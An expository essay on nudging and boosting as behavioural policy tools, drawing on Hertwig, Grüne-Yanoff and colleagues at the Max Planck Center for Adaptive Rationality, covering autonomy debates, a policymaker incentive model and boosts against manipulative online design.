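# Nudging and boosting in the work of the Max Planck Center for Adaptive Rationality, and their use online

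## What nudges and boosts are and how they differ

Nudging and boosting are two ways of applying research on human decision making to public policy. Both leave people free to choose, and neither relies on bans, taxes or payments. A nudge changes how options appear at the moment of decision, so that more people end up with the option the designer intended. A boost gives people a skill, a rule or clearer information that helps them decide for themselves. An employer who wants staff to save for old age could nudge them by enrolling everyone in a pension plan and letting anyone opt out. The employer could also boost them by teaching a few simple rules for managing money.

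The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff drew this distinction in papers from 2016 and 2017, after nudging had spread through government. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had made the idea famous with their 2008 book *Nudge*. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team began work in 2010, and in 2015 President Barack Obama directed US federal agencies to use behavioural science, with particular attention to default options (Hertwig, 2017, *When to consider boosting*). Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff credited nudging with this success but thought it a mistake to treat it as the only policy that behavioural science supports.

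Hertwig directs the Center for Adaptive Rationality, which is part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In June 2026 it was one of the institute's four research centres, with a fifth due to start that autumn, according to the organisation chart in the institute's *SPOTLIGHT 2026* (2026). The same year, the German Psychological Society chose Hertwig for its highest distinction, partly for his work on boosting, according to the institute's *Wilhelm Wundt Medal 2026 awarded to Ralph Hertwig* (2026). Stefan Herzog heads the Center's research on boosting and is one of Hertwig's deputies, according to Herzog's *Research profile and short bio*. Grüne-Yanoff wrote the founding papers while at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

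### The two definitions

Thaler and Sunstein defined nudges in terms of choice architecture, which is how options are arranged and presented, including their defaults, order, and wording. A nudge is any aspect of choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban forbids an option.

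The term "nudge" covers a great deal, and Sunstein later divided nudges into two kinds. Educative nudges, such as reminders, warnings and nutrition labels, inform a choice. Non-educative nudges, such as defaults or the order of items on a menu, work without informing or teaching anyone. Defaults are the standard example, and their effects can be large. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, cite data on two pension plans that enrolled new employees automatically. In the plan with a default contribution of 3 per cent of pay, 28 per cent of employees ended up at that rate, compared with 49 per cent in the plan with a 6 per cent default.

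Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig consider only non-educative nudges really new, since governments had always informed and warned people. Their 2016 paper therefore uses a narrower definition than Thaler and Sunstein's, in which a nudge steers people towards their own goals by exploiting a documented weakness in how they think. It uses features that people would claim not to care about, such as an option's position in a list, and they can easily reverse the result. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig admit that this definition is contestable, and it does make nudging and boosting look more different than the broad definition does.

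Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, define boosts as interventions that target people's competence, whereas nudges target their immediate behavior. The competence can be narrow, like keeping accounts, or broad, like understanding statistics. A boost can work on the mind, by teaching a strategy or routine, on the environment, by changing the format of information, or on both. The people it is for must be able to see its purpose, and they can turn it down.

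One of Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's examples of a boost comes from a study of small-business owners by Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar. The trainers told owners to keep business and household money in separate drawers, and to move cash between them only with a written IOU, instead of teaching them double-entry bookkeeping. At the end of the month, owners could count the money in the business drawer to find their profit. This training improved financial practice more than a standard accounting course did. It also illustrates how Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish boosts from ordinary schooling. In their view, boosts teach procedures more than facts, mostly to adults, in minutes or hours, and ideally when the need arises. Other boosts they list strengthen self-control or help people make predictions when the risks are unknown.

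### The dispute about the mind

Nudging and boosting are based on two research programmes whose researchers disagree about how well people think. Both programmes start from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which is that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power.

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the heuristics-and-biases programme, which compares human judgment with the rules of logic, probability and rational choice. Researchers in the programme have catalogued many systematic departures from these rules. They attribute them to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but produce predictable errors. Kahneman later described the mind as two systems, a fast automatic one that generates the errors and a slow deliberate one that could correct them but often fails to. Even experts make these mistakes, which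 suggests that training does little. If that is right, policymakers have good reason to make use of the errors instead of trying to correct them. For example, inertia keeps people from joining a pension plan, so a policymaker can have them enrolled automatically and rely on the same inertia to keep them in it.

Psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, Hertwig among them, have reached a more favourable verdict in their research on simple heuristics since the 1990s. They treat a heuristic as a strategy that ignores some information, and study which environments it suits. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a decision tree for doctors who screen patients for depressed mood. The doctor asks at most four yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the patient has cried more than usual in the past week, and a "no" ends the screening. On epidemiological data, the tree did as well as two more complex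 models that used, on average, almost five times as many cues. Simple rules can even predict better than complex ones, because a complex model may fit the quirks of a small sample and then predict new cases badly. On this view, people often make poor decisions because they used the wrong tool for the setting or received confusing information, and boosts can remedy both problems.

The two programmes clash most directly over probability. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, use the case of an outpatient clinic where 10 per cent of walk-in patients have sepsis. A patient with sepsis has an 80 per cent chance of showing a certain set of symptoms: high fever, chills and skin lesions. A patient without it has a 10 per cent chance. Someone walks in with the symptoms. How likely is sepsis? Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives

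(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

Kahneman and Tversky's programme found that people handle such problems badly and tend to neglect the base rate, here the 10 per cent. The same problem looks much easier when it is stated in numbers of patients. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 also show them. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47 per cent, have sepsis. Such counts, called natural frequencies, already contain the base rate, so there is less to calculate. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better with natural frequencies even without instruction, and later studies found the same among doctors and lawyers.

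This is good evidence that at least one famous bias depends heavily on how the experimenter words the problem. Herzog and Hertwig think the point applies more widely. Experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, which let people practise and gave them feedback, had found human judgment to be fairly good, whereas the heuristics-and-biases experiments mostly used written scenarios with no chance to learn. Still, a better format doesn't reduce procrastination or impatience, the weaknesses that pension nudges exploit. Boosting assumes only that people's ways of thinking and motivating themselves can change with reasonable effort, so it doesn't require the simple-heuristics programme to be right about everything.

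Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig use mammography screening to show how the two views lead to different policies. Screening reduces deaths from breast cancer from 5 to 4 in every 1,000 women over about ten years. A health ministry can truthfully call this a 20 per cent reduction, and a nudger could choose that figure because it sounds larger and will draw more women to screening. A booster would give the absolute numbers, or teach women to ask for them, and accept that some will then decide against the test.

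### Short-term and long-term boosts

The sepsis problem also shows the difference between short-term and long-term boosts. If a health authority prints the counts in a leaflet, doctors and patients who read it will understand this test in this clinic. This is a short-term boost because the help is tied to one context. Teaching doctors to convert probabilities into counts themselves is a long-term boost because they can use the skill on any test they meet. The training is simple. Learners imagine 100 patients, split them into sick and healthy using the base rate, split each group by how often the symptoms occur, and divide the number of sick patients with symptoms by the number of all patients with symptoms. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this with a computer tutorial, and learners still had the skill 15 weeks later.

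Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that short-term boosts and educative nudges largely overlap. A leaflet that explains a risk clearly could be called either. They therefore limit their systematic comparison to long-term boosts and non-educative nudges, and its seven points do not fully apply to the cases in between.

### Seven differences, seen in a pension plan

The nudge in their comparison is Save More Tomorrow, which Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi published in 2004. It relies on people's weakness for money they could spend now, which is much less strong when the choice is some way off, and on their tendency to stay in their current arrangement. The programme asks employees to commit today to higher pension contributions that begin with future pay rises. The increases happen automatically unless the employee opts out. Among employees who had said they could not afford an immediate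 pay cut, 79 per cent joined.

No comparable savings boost existed, so Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketched one with two parts. The first would teach rules of thumb, such as dividing savings equally among the available investments, instead of lessons on compound interest and inflation. The second would strengthen how connected people feel to their future selves. In experiments by Hal Hershfield and colleagues, participants who interacted with digitally aged images of themselves became more willing to choose a later payment over an immediate one. An employee who learned to take the perspective of their future self could use it whenever a present pleasure would have bad consequences later. Whether people can learn to do this without the images is a separate question. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not claim that their boost would raise savings more than Save More Tomorrow does.

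Save More Tomorrow is meant to raise the contribution rate, so an employee who drops out counts against the plan's success. The savings boost is meant to improve the employee's ability to plan, so someone who learns the rules and then decides to spend the money on a child's education has still benefited. The nudge is based on findings about bias and inertia, while the boost is based on findings about which simple procedures people can learn and use well.

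Nudges and boosts also differ in their causal pathway. Save More Tomorrow leaves the employee's impatience and inertia unchanged and designs the plan around them. Without inertia, more people would cancel the increases. The boost works only through something the employee learns or starts to do. This difference goes with different assumptions about the mind's architecture. The nudge fits the two-system account, in which the automatic system is hard to retrain, while the boost requires only that mental habits can be changed.

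The programmes also differ in ambition. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call nudging "local repair". Save More Tomorrow, for example, repairs one decision that employees make at one workplace, but does not help them when they take out a loan or compare mortgages. A savings boost should also work in those settings, including ones that a lender has designed for its own profit.

The authors argue that a nudge can work on people who do not understand how it works. An employee may know that contributions rise by default and still not realise how much the default influences the decision to stay in the plan. A boost cannot work this way because it needs the person's cooperation, and from this they infer that boosts respect autonomy better.

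The remaining difference is reversibility, which they use as a practical test. If the intervention is removed, everything else stays the same and people go back to their earlier behaviour, it was probably a nudge; if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. By this reasoning, employees would return to their old saving habits once Save More Tomorrow ended, whereas people who had learned the rules of thumb would still know them after the course.

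Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow one exception. A nudge that acts on people repeatedly, such as a rearranged cafeteria or a savings plan that runs for years, may create habits that outlast it, and they say it has then "turned into a boost". This keeps the test consistent, but if every nudge with lasting effects becomes a boost by definition, the test cannot show that the effects of nudges don't last. The test also misclassifies some boosts. A risk leaflet stops helping people once it is gone, and a course has no lasting effect if people forget it, but that doesn't make either one a nudge. Accordingly, in their 2025 version of the comparison, Herzog and Hertwig claim lasting effects only for long-term boosts that succeed.

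The authors say that the seven differences are not independent. Most follow from one of them, which is whether the intervention changes what a person can do or only the situation they act in.

### Self-nudging

Changing the situation can itself be a skill, as in self-nudging, where people alter their own choice architecture to serve their own goals. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting Decision Making* gives two everyday examples: keeping cookies at the back of a top shelf and turning off smartphone notifications. Samuli Reijula and Hertwig developed the idea in a 2022 paper, which calls a person who does this a "citizen choice architect".

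These cases work the same way as a cafeteria that hides the desserts. Hertwig still classes self-nudging as a boost, because people first have to learn why a change in their surroundings works and how to make it. They also know about the change, choose it themselves and can undo it. A self-nudger has only one person's goals to consider, while a public designer has to guess what thousands of strangers want. People may well eat the cookies quickly once they are back on the counter, so the reversibility test has to apply to what people have learned rather than to where the cookies are kept.

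### When to boost and when to nudge

In a 2017 paper, Hertwig gave policymakers six rules for choosing between nudging and boosting, which Herzog and Hertwig turned into a short checklist in 2025. Boosting requires people to be both able and motivated to learn. The natural-frequency training takes less than two hours, but it does not help someone who cannot or does not want to do basic arithmetic. A default may serve such a person better, but Hertwig warns that people in this position may also struggle to opt out of a default that does not suit them.

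The checklist's next questions, about the nudge, are whether policymakers know what people want and whether goals differ between people or conflict within the same person. A default that makes everyone an organ donor will include some people who object but never get around to opting out. A pension default may suit most employees but hurt a parent who needs the money for school fees. Boosts are less likely to impose the wrong goal because they let individuals choose their own.

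Another question is whether the nudge must stay hidden to work. Hertwig considers a nudge paternalistic if people would reject it once they learned about it, and he thinks officials should not adopt policies they could not defend in public.

Governments that design choices may serve donors or lobbyists, and companies may build what Hertwig calls "toxic" choice architectures. A common industry technique is to report a treatment's benefits as relative risks, which look big, and its side effects as absolute risks, which look small. Patients who understand both formats are protected from this technique, whoever wrote the brochure. Hertwig also cites his game-theoretic analysis with Michael Ryall, in which policymakers avoid curing a bias because they may want to exploit it again later, though he is unsure how far it applies to real governments.

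The last question on the checklist is whether the aim is lasting behaviour that carries over to new settings. A few memorable rules about food might influence what pupils buy on the way home from school, whereas a redesigned school cafeteria does not. Hertwig's original list also included a rule, missing from the checklist, to consider the other approach if one carries a substantial danger of unforeseen harm. For example, people steered towards salad in a cafeteria might feel entitled to a larger dinner.

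The tone changed between the two versions. In 2017 Hertwig said that the aim was not to show that boosts are better, and treated lasting effects and side effects as things to weigh against other advantages and disadvantages. In the 2025 version, a "yes" to any one of the questions makes a nudge "questionable". Taken literally, that is too strict. One of the questions is whether the private sector can create toxic choice architectures. In a market economy it nearly always can, so nearly every nudge would be questionable, including automatic pension enrolment.

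The choice between a nudge and a boost should depend partly on who controls the setting in which people decide. In a workplace pension, the employer controls the enrolment form, few employees would object to some income in old age, and a default requires no effort from them. The case for a nudge there is strong, and Hertwig accepts that it is stronger if financial education fails to raise savings. Outside work, lenders and sellers design the choices, so the employer's default doesn't apply and a boost can help more. An employer can also do both, by enrolling staff automatically and teaching them how to judge whether the plan suits them.

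## Whether boosts respect autonomy better than nudges

The claim that boosts respect autonomy better rests on their need for a person's cooperation. Nobody can learn a rule for managing money, for example, without paying attention to it and trying it out. People cannot cooperate with something they do not know about, so a boost has to be visible and its purpose clear. They must also judge whether the skill is worth having and when to use it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that, on the dominant philosophical accounts of autonomy, boosts respect it more than nudges do, especially nudges that bypass deliberation.

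The economist Amartya Sen's idea of "reasoned scrutiny" sets a standard for that judgement. For Sen, rational people examine their goals and values as well as the means of reaching them. A course in medical statistics helps with this, because it lets patients question what a doctor or a brochure tells them. A rule such as dividing savings equally among investments gives people less to examine. Some boosts even work by making behaviour automatic. Someone forming an implementation intention decides in advance, for instance, to put on their running shoes when they get home from work. They deliberate when they make the plan so that they won't have to deliberate again when they get home.

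### Where cooperation runs out

The argument that boosts respect autonomy because they need people's cooperation fits long-term boosts best. A leaflet that states risks as natural frequencies helps readers even if they have had no training, and they never agreed to the format. The leaflet is still defensible because it is accurate and leaves the decision to the reader, but the argument about cooperation does not apply to it.

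Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that a school curtails its pupils' autonomy if it makes a boost part of the compulsory curriculum. Several of the boosts that Hertwig and colleagues now recommend are school lessons. One can defend compulsory lessons by arguing that they make children more autonomous as adults, but this defence relies on the lessons' results and no longer on the pupils' consent.

The other case is a parent who learns to do playful maths with a child at bedtime. The parent takes part freely and gains a skill, then uses it to steer the child. So a boost may respect the autonomy of the person who receives it without respecting the autonomy of the people they use the skill on.

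Some nudges require people's cooperation. Employees have to agree to join Save More Tomorrow, for example, whereas pupils taught a boost in a compulsory lesson have not agreed to take part.

### Who has to prove what

Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, argues that nudgers have a burden of proof that boosters do not. Both accept that what is good for people depends on their own considered attitudes. A nudge works whether or not people understand or approve of it, so its designer has to show that people were making a mistake, that the nudge leaves them better off, and that the way it works does not spoil the benefit. A boost works only if people understand it, approve of it and take part, so on this view the booster does not have to settle these questions for them. Grüne-Yanoff allows that nudgers may be able to meet this burden in many situations.

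This is an advantage where policymakers know little about what people want. But boosters still bear some of the burden, because someone has to decide which rule to teach, and people who sign up for a savings course usually can't tell whether its rules are good. Their consent shows that they wanted to learn about saving, but it doesn't show that the advice will make them better off.

### A policymaker who prefers to nudge

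Both arguments so far assume that policymakers mean to serve the people they nudge. In *Nudge Versus Boost: Agency Dynamics Under Libertarian Paternalism*, Hertwig and Michael Ryall (2020) dropped that assumption and worked out what a policymaker would then do.

In their model, a citizen repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is better for the citizen, and the policymaker may or may not prefer it too. The citizen also sees a context, such as a cafeteria layout or a test result, and a persistent bias distorts how they respond to it. The policymaker can do nothing, nudge by changing the context that the citizen perceives, or boost. The boost is free and works immediately. It permanently removes the bias, so the policymaker can no longer nudge the citizen.

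If the choice came up only once, the policymaker would have no reason to withhold the boost whenever both sides wanted the same action. Repetition changes this. Suppose that the two agree in one context and disagree in another, and that nudges work in both. Let *A* be what the policymaker expects to gain per period from getting their way where the two agree, and *B* the same for where they disagree, each weighted by how often that context arises. A policymaker who always nudges gets their way everywhere and expects

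*A* + *B*

per period. After a boost, the citizen follows their own interests, and the policymaker expects only

*A* − *B*.

A policymaker who boosted would therefore lose 2*B* in every later period. They never boost, even when a boost would suit both sides equally well, because it would destroy a tool they expect to need later.

Hertwig and Ryall illustrate this with an older patient whose symptoms are caused by colon cancer in 5 per cent of cases and by colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, in the rest. A test identifies each disease correctly 90 per cent of the time. The patient dislikes conventional medicine and would accept it only for cancer. Because cancer is rare among people with these symptoms, the patient has only a 32 per cent chance of having it even if the test indicates cancer. Given this patient's preferences, natural remedies are the better choice whatever the test result.

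A patient who ignores the base rate follows the test, and gets the treatment they would have wanted for their actual disease 90 per cent of the time. A boost raises this to 95 per cent. The policymaker wants colitis patients to take a drug that works for 70 per cent of them, and older cancer patients to forgo expensive treatment that barely prolongs their lives. Nudging patients towards these choices cuts their success rate to 10 per cent. Many readers will side with the policymaker about the colitis drug, and Hertwig and Ryall stress that such a policymaker may be acting on principle, but success in the model depends only on what the patient wants.

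However, the policymaker will boost if nudges do not work in the context where the two sides agree and the immediate gain from boosting outweighs the later loss. The prospect of losing office can also lead the policymaker to boost. In a version of the model with a three-period term and a reward for satisfying the citizen, the policymaker never boosts in the first period, and boosts later only if the reward is large enough and bad results have put it at risk, so a citizen who happens to do well despite the nudges gets no boost.

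Assuming that the boost is free strengthens the result, since a policymaker who withholds a free boost would also withhold a costly one. But the model also assumes that the citizen never learns from experience and that no school, newspaper or rival party can supply the boost, which makes the result easier to reach. The model therefore shows that a policymaker could have a motive for keeping people easy to nudge, but not how many do. If many do, people cannot rely on the governments they most need protection from to teach them, and the case for independent sources of boosts is strong.

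### Whether the categories make a moral difference

Sunstein replied to the original distinction that "some of the best nudges are boosts". Educative nudges such as warnings and clear statistics are also meant to improve people's ability to choose for themselves, so in Sunstein's view boosts are one kind of nudge.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff answer that educative nudges have a narrower aim than boosts. A government can require a clear label on a medicine, but it cannot control everything that drug companies, doctors and patient groups say about risk. Boosts are meant to help people where required labels and warnings do not reach. They add that *Nudge* has no index entry for "competence", "knowledge" or "skills", though this is weak evidence. The difference in reach does distinguish a course in statistics from a label, but not morally, because a plain warning is also visible and appeals to the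 reader's judgement. If those features make an intervention respectful, the moral distinction is between non-educative nudges and a group that includes both educative nudges and boosts.

Andrew Sims and Thomas Müller (2018), in *Nudge Versus Boost: A Distinction Without a Normative Difference*, go further and argue that the fact that a policy is a boost does not show that it is permissible. That inference requires a way to distinguish boosts from nudges that marks a moral difference without presupposing one. Sims and Müller consider distinguishing them by paradigmatic examples and by causal mechanisms, and conclude that neither method marks a moral difference without circularity.

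The risk leaflet shows how classifying interventions as nudges or boosts can become circular. Suppose we start with a default as a clear nudge and a statistics course as a clear boost, then classify everything else by resemblance. The leaflet resembles the default because a designer changed how the information looks, but it also resembles the course because readers come to understand the risk. Deciding which resemblance counts requires a view about what matters morally, which the classification was supposed to provide.

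It takes a moral judgement to distinguish nudges from boosts by mechanism instead, with nudges exploiting weaknesses and boosts supporting competences. A brochure that says mammography cuts deaths by 20 per cent works through readers' response to a format, and so does a leaflet that gives the absolute numbers. It is reasonable to call the first exploitation and the second support, because the first misleads and the second informs, but that moral judgement has to be made before the two can be sorted by mechanism.

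Defenders of boosts can partly answer this objection, because researchers can test whether people have learned something they can use on new problems without relying on a moral theory. This gives long-term boosts a non-circular definition, but it doesn't show that boosts are permissible, since a compulsory lesson can also leave a lasting skill. Whether an intervention is permissible depends more on consent, openness and accuracy than on whether it is called a boost or a nudge, and a nudge can have all three.

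### Self-nudging and borrowed consent

Self-nudging makes the definition harder to apply. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) lists one sec, a phone app that makes users wait before a social media app opens, among its "tried-and-tested boosts". As with the hidden cookies, the old behaviour may return once the app is gone, so applying the reversibility test requires checking what the user has learned.

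Treating the advice to install the app as the intervention instead does not help, because the behaviour can continue long after the advice has ended if the app is still on the phone. A better test would be whether people find another way to protect their attention if they lose the app, or protect it on a new device without prompting. Someone who installed the app because a friend said so, and never understood why it helped, has gained little skill, even if the app is useful.

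Even so, few people would object to that installation, because the user chose it and can undo it. This suggests that self-nudging respects autonomy mainly because the user is in control, whether or not they have learned anything. The philosopher Luc Bovens uses this point against the claim that boosting is morally superior.

Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, asks why consent should count only when people nudge themselves. Someone who wants to eat better can rearrange their own kitchen, but they can also ask their spouse to plan healthy meals or pick an employer whose canteen makes healthy eating easy. In each case they allow the nudge. Citizens can likewise elect a government that nudges them, and Bovens sees no reason not to call this a way of building their joint capacities. To protect people who object, such nudges should be transparent and easy to resist.

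The analogy is good, but it weakens with each step. A person who asks their spouse to hide the biscuits has agreed to that particular nudge and can withdraw the request at any time. A voter has agreed to very few specific nudges, may have voted for the other side, and must wait years for the next election. In Hertwig and Ryall's model, elected officials may also use the permission for their own ends. These are differences of degree, however, and an openly debated pension default with a simple opt-out form has much of what makes self-nudging acceptable.

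### The 2025 exchange

Bovens was responding to a paper without the neutral tone of 2017. In it, Hertwig, the psychologists Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher, and the health researcher Robert West wrote that the "deficit model" behind nudging "urgently needs to be replaced". *Beyond Nudging*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's notes to a podcast episode, likewise presents Hertwig as arguing for a major shift to boosting, supported by regulations and incentives.

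Hertwig and colleagues give two reasons to care about agency. The ethical reason is that people cannot be free and autonomous unless society helps them develop the ability to act for themselves. The practical reason is that people who do not understand why their behaviour is changing may slip back, compensate elsewhere or resist. The main example is Britain's response to Covid-19. Officials feared that the public would tire of restrictions, and the government did not tell people to stay at home until 23 March 2020, a delay that may have caused tens of thousands of deaths. Most people complied for far longer than officials had expected. This is strong evidence against the officials' low opinion of the public, but weaker evidence against nudging, because postponing a lockdown is not a nudge, and a government can set a pension default without thinking that its citizens are weak.

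Bovens tests the ethical case with an infographic on breast screening that uses simple counts, as boosters recommend. It shows 200 women with screening and 200 without. Three of the screened women die of breast cancer, compared with four of the unscreened women. Twelve screened women survive after treatment. Of these, eight would also have been treated and survived without screening, three would never have known that they had cancer, and one would have died without screening. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic. In its own leaflet, it says in words that screening saves one life for every 200 women screened and leads to three unnecessary treatments, or about 1,300 lives and 4,000 treatments a year. Bovens suspects that officials feared the picture would put women off, and thinks it may be right to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

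Hertwig and the three co-authors reply that the graphic is incomplete because it leaves out false alarms and the distress and medical harm they cause, which women also need to know about. They trust neither the medical industry, which has its own interests, nor well-meaning officials to weigh these harms on women's behalf. But adding the false alarms would probably put more women off screening, so Hertwig and his co-authors take a side in the conflict Bovens describes without removing it. Bovens accepts that women are entitled to refuse screening. His objection does not challenge the claim about autonomy, but he questions whether autonomy should always come before saving lives.

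Choosing which numbers to present is another difficulty for boosters. One life in 200 is five times the benefit that Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig gave in 2016, which was one life in 1,000 over about ten years. Both figures are easy to understand, but whoever writes the leaflet still has to choose an estimate and a time span, and that choice will influence how many women attend.

Bovens also doubts that labels such as "nudge" and "boost" help with moral assessment at all, and thinks that each policy has to be judged on its details. The four authors answer that labels give policymakers a convenient way to refer to a set of ideas and signal the values behind them. This defends the labels as useful shorthand, but it does not answer the objection, shared by Sims and Müller and Bovens, that a policy is not better just because one of the labels applies to it.

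### Blame and inequality

The remaining objections concern what boosting might displace. In a 2023 paper, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued that interventions on individuals tend to have modest effects and crowd out system-level interventions. They said politicians and business leaders like individual interventions because these put responsibility on individuals. Hertwig and colleagues cite the paper against nudging, which they say can absolve governments of their duty to deal with obesity or poverty. Bovens points out that the argument applies to boosts too. Longer family meals may help children eat better, but some families live in areas without decent food shops, and a maths app doesn't make school funding more equal.

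Boosting may even be more open than nudging to the criticism that it shifts blame onto individuals. People can easily tell someone who has taken a course on managing money that they should have known better, whereas an employee is hard to blame for a default that someone else chose badly.

Herzog and Hertwig recognise the danger and call it the trap of individualising responsibility. They describe capable citizens as a "first line of response" that complements slower, systemic measures. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* also warns policymakers not to shift responsibility from companies to individuals. Hertwig and his co-authors say in their exchange with Bovens that they have nothing against seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes. They add that laws restraining companies exist because people fought for them, which takes competence and organisation.

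That last point is fair, but the six boosts they list in 2025 teach people to read statistics, separate business money from household money, check sources, do maths with their children, limit their phone use and plan family meals. Bovens notes that none of them helps people act together. This matters because good individual decisions are sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient for a good collective outcome, as Samuli Reijula, Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues explain in *Nudge, Boost, or Design?*. They add that both nudging and boosting largely ignore how people's choices interact. Fishers may all understand that the stock is shrinking and still overfish, because anyone who holds back leaves the catch to the others, so a quota would help them more than a course. The criticism is notable because Reijula also developed self-nudging with Hertwig. As for crowding out, saying that boosts should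 complement regulation does not show that they will. That depends on whether governments still regulate once they have a cheap programme to point to.

Boosts also require time, effort and some basic skills, which some people have less of than others. The institute accepts that people from poorer backgrounds often have fewer resources for demanding boosts, and that boosting could therefore widen existing gaps. Hertwig responds that boosts "must be applicable and fair to all". There is some evidence that they can be. Herzog and Hertwig cite a short school training in self-regulation that narrowed the gap in higher education enrolment between richer and poorer pupils. Hertwig and colleagues cite the bedtime maths app, which helped the children of maths-anxious parents catch up with their peers.

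The school example suggests that putting boosts into ordinary lessons is the most reliable way to reach everyone. Voluntary courses let people decline, but they will tend to attract those who already have the time and confidence to learn. Compulsory lessons reach the others too, but they remove the consent on which the case for boosts was based.

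## What boosts can do against manipulative websites and apps

To nudge people, a government needs some control over the setting in which they make decisions. It can design a tax form or a pension scheme, but private companies design most of the internet, mostly for profit. The Center for Adaptive Rationality turned to online life largely for this reason. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) argues that well-meaning public officials are at a serious disadvantage there, because companies have the data, the money and the power to change the interface.

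Companies can also change websites and apps quickly. A city may need years to build bike lanes, but a website can get a new default setting in less than a day. Its owner can show different versions of a page to different users and keep the one that holds their attention longest. On large platforms, small changes can affect many people. In one Facebook experiment, users saw an "I voted" button with the faces of friends who had clicked it. They were 0.39 per cent more likely to vote than users who saw no faces, and by 2020 Facebook had 2.7 billion monthly users.

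Kozyreva and colleagues conclude that boosts may last longer online than nudges. A nudge built into a page disappears when the company redesigns the page, but people can still use a skill they have learned, including on other sites. This is a good argument for teaching general skills, such as checking who runs a website, but a weaker one for teaching people where an app keeps its privacy settings, because a redesign can move them.

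In 2025, Herzog and Hertwig compared the online world to ultra-processed food. They call an environment ultra-processed if companies have engineered its products and choice architecture to exploit human psychology and physiology, usually for profit. Ultra-processed foods provide an estimated 57.9 per cent of the average American's calories. A public canteen can put fruit at eye level, but people get most of their calories from ultra-processed food at home or in shops and restaurants, where public nudgers have little influence. Regularly eating fatty, sugary food can reduce people's liking for low-fat food, so companies end up shaping the tastes they cater to.

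The comparison explains well why public nudges reach so little of online life. The claim about tastes is harder to apply online, because Herzog and Hertwig's evidence for it comes from food. People may scroll for longer than they intend without their tastes changing.

### Four challenges

Kozyreva and colleagues describe four challenges that people face online: manipulative choice architecture, algorithms that select what they see, false information, and distraction.

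Manipulative choice architecture includes dark patterns, interface designs that coerce, steer or deceive users into unintended choices that serve the provider. One type is the "roach motel", which is easy to enter and hard to leave. In 2020, creating an Amazon account took a few clicks, but deleting one meant hunting for the option and then writing to customer service. Another type is "forced continuity", where a free trial becomes a paid subscription without advance notice or an easy way to cancel.

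The paper distinguishes manipulation from coercion. A manipulator covertly exploits a weakness to steer people but leaves them their options, whereas a coercer removes every option but one, for example by making users either accept the privacy terms or delete their account. A boost that teaches people to recognise covert influence may help them resist it, but it cannot restore an option that the company has taken away.

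Algorithms are useful because they select from more online content than anyone could read. But users cannot see how the algorithms work, and the companies that run them may have different goals from their users. YouTube, for example, designed its recommendations mainly to increase viewing time. In an experiment with a simulated search engine, Epstein and Robertson found that rankings favouring one candidate could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. Researchers disagree about how far algorithms narrow people's views in practice. Bakshy and colleagues found that Facebook users' own choices, not the algorithm, limited how much they saw of opinions they disagreed with.

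False information spreads well partly because it is surprising. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories on Twitter travelled faster and further than true ones and provoked more fear, disgust and surprise. But they studied only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so their result may not hold for news in general.

Unpredictable rewards are a common source of distraction. People keep checking their phones because the next like or message could come at any moment, much as gamblers keep playing a slot machine. Notifications can disrupt a demanding task even if the person does not look at the phone.

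### Four tools

The paper offers four kinds of boost in response. One of them, self-nudging, is meant mainly for manipulative design and distraction. People can allow notifications only from close contacts and receive other messages at set times. They then check less often because they know when the next reward is due. They can also move tempting apps into a folder, change their privacy defaults or install a program that blocks certain sites. Kozyreva and colleagues think this is more realistic than expecting people to detect and resist every attempt at influence, which would take "superhuman ability".

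But self-nudgers can use only the controls available to them. Facebook let users decide whether it could use data from its partners to show them adverts, but not whether it collected the data. Having some control can even mislead people. Brandimarte and colleagues found that people who felt more in control of their private information became more willing to reveal sensitive details.

The second tool is deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use information. Orchestras do this when they audition musicians behind a screen so that the judges cannot see who is playing. Online, people might decide not to search for their symptoms or read health advice from celebrities. This is sensible when much of the available information is bad, or when someone has published it to distract them. Researchers estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments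 a year, largely to draw attention away from real problems.

The Center's later work emphasises critical ignoring, which Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) define as the ability to choose what to ignore and where to spend one's limited attention. To ignore the right things, people must know which sources are unreliable. Critical ignoring draws on more than one of the 2020 tools. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cognition in Online Environments* lists self-nudging and lateral reading among the interventions that the Center tests to build digital competences.

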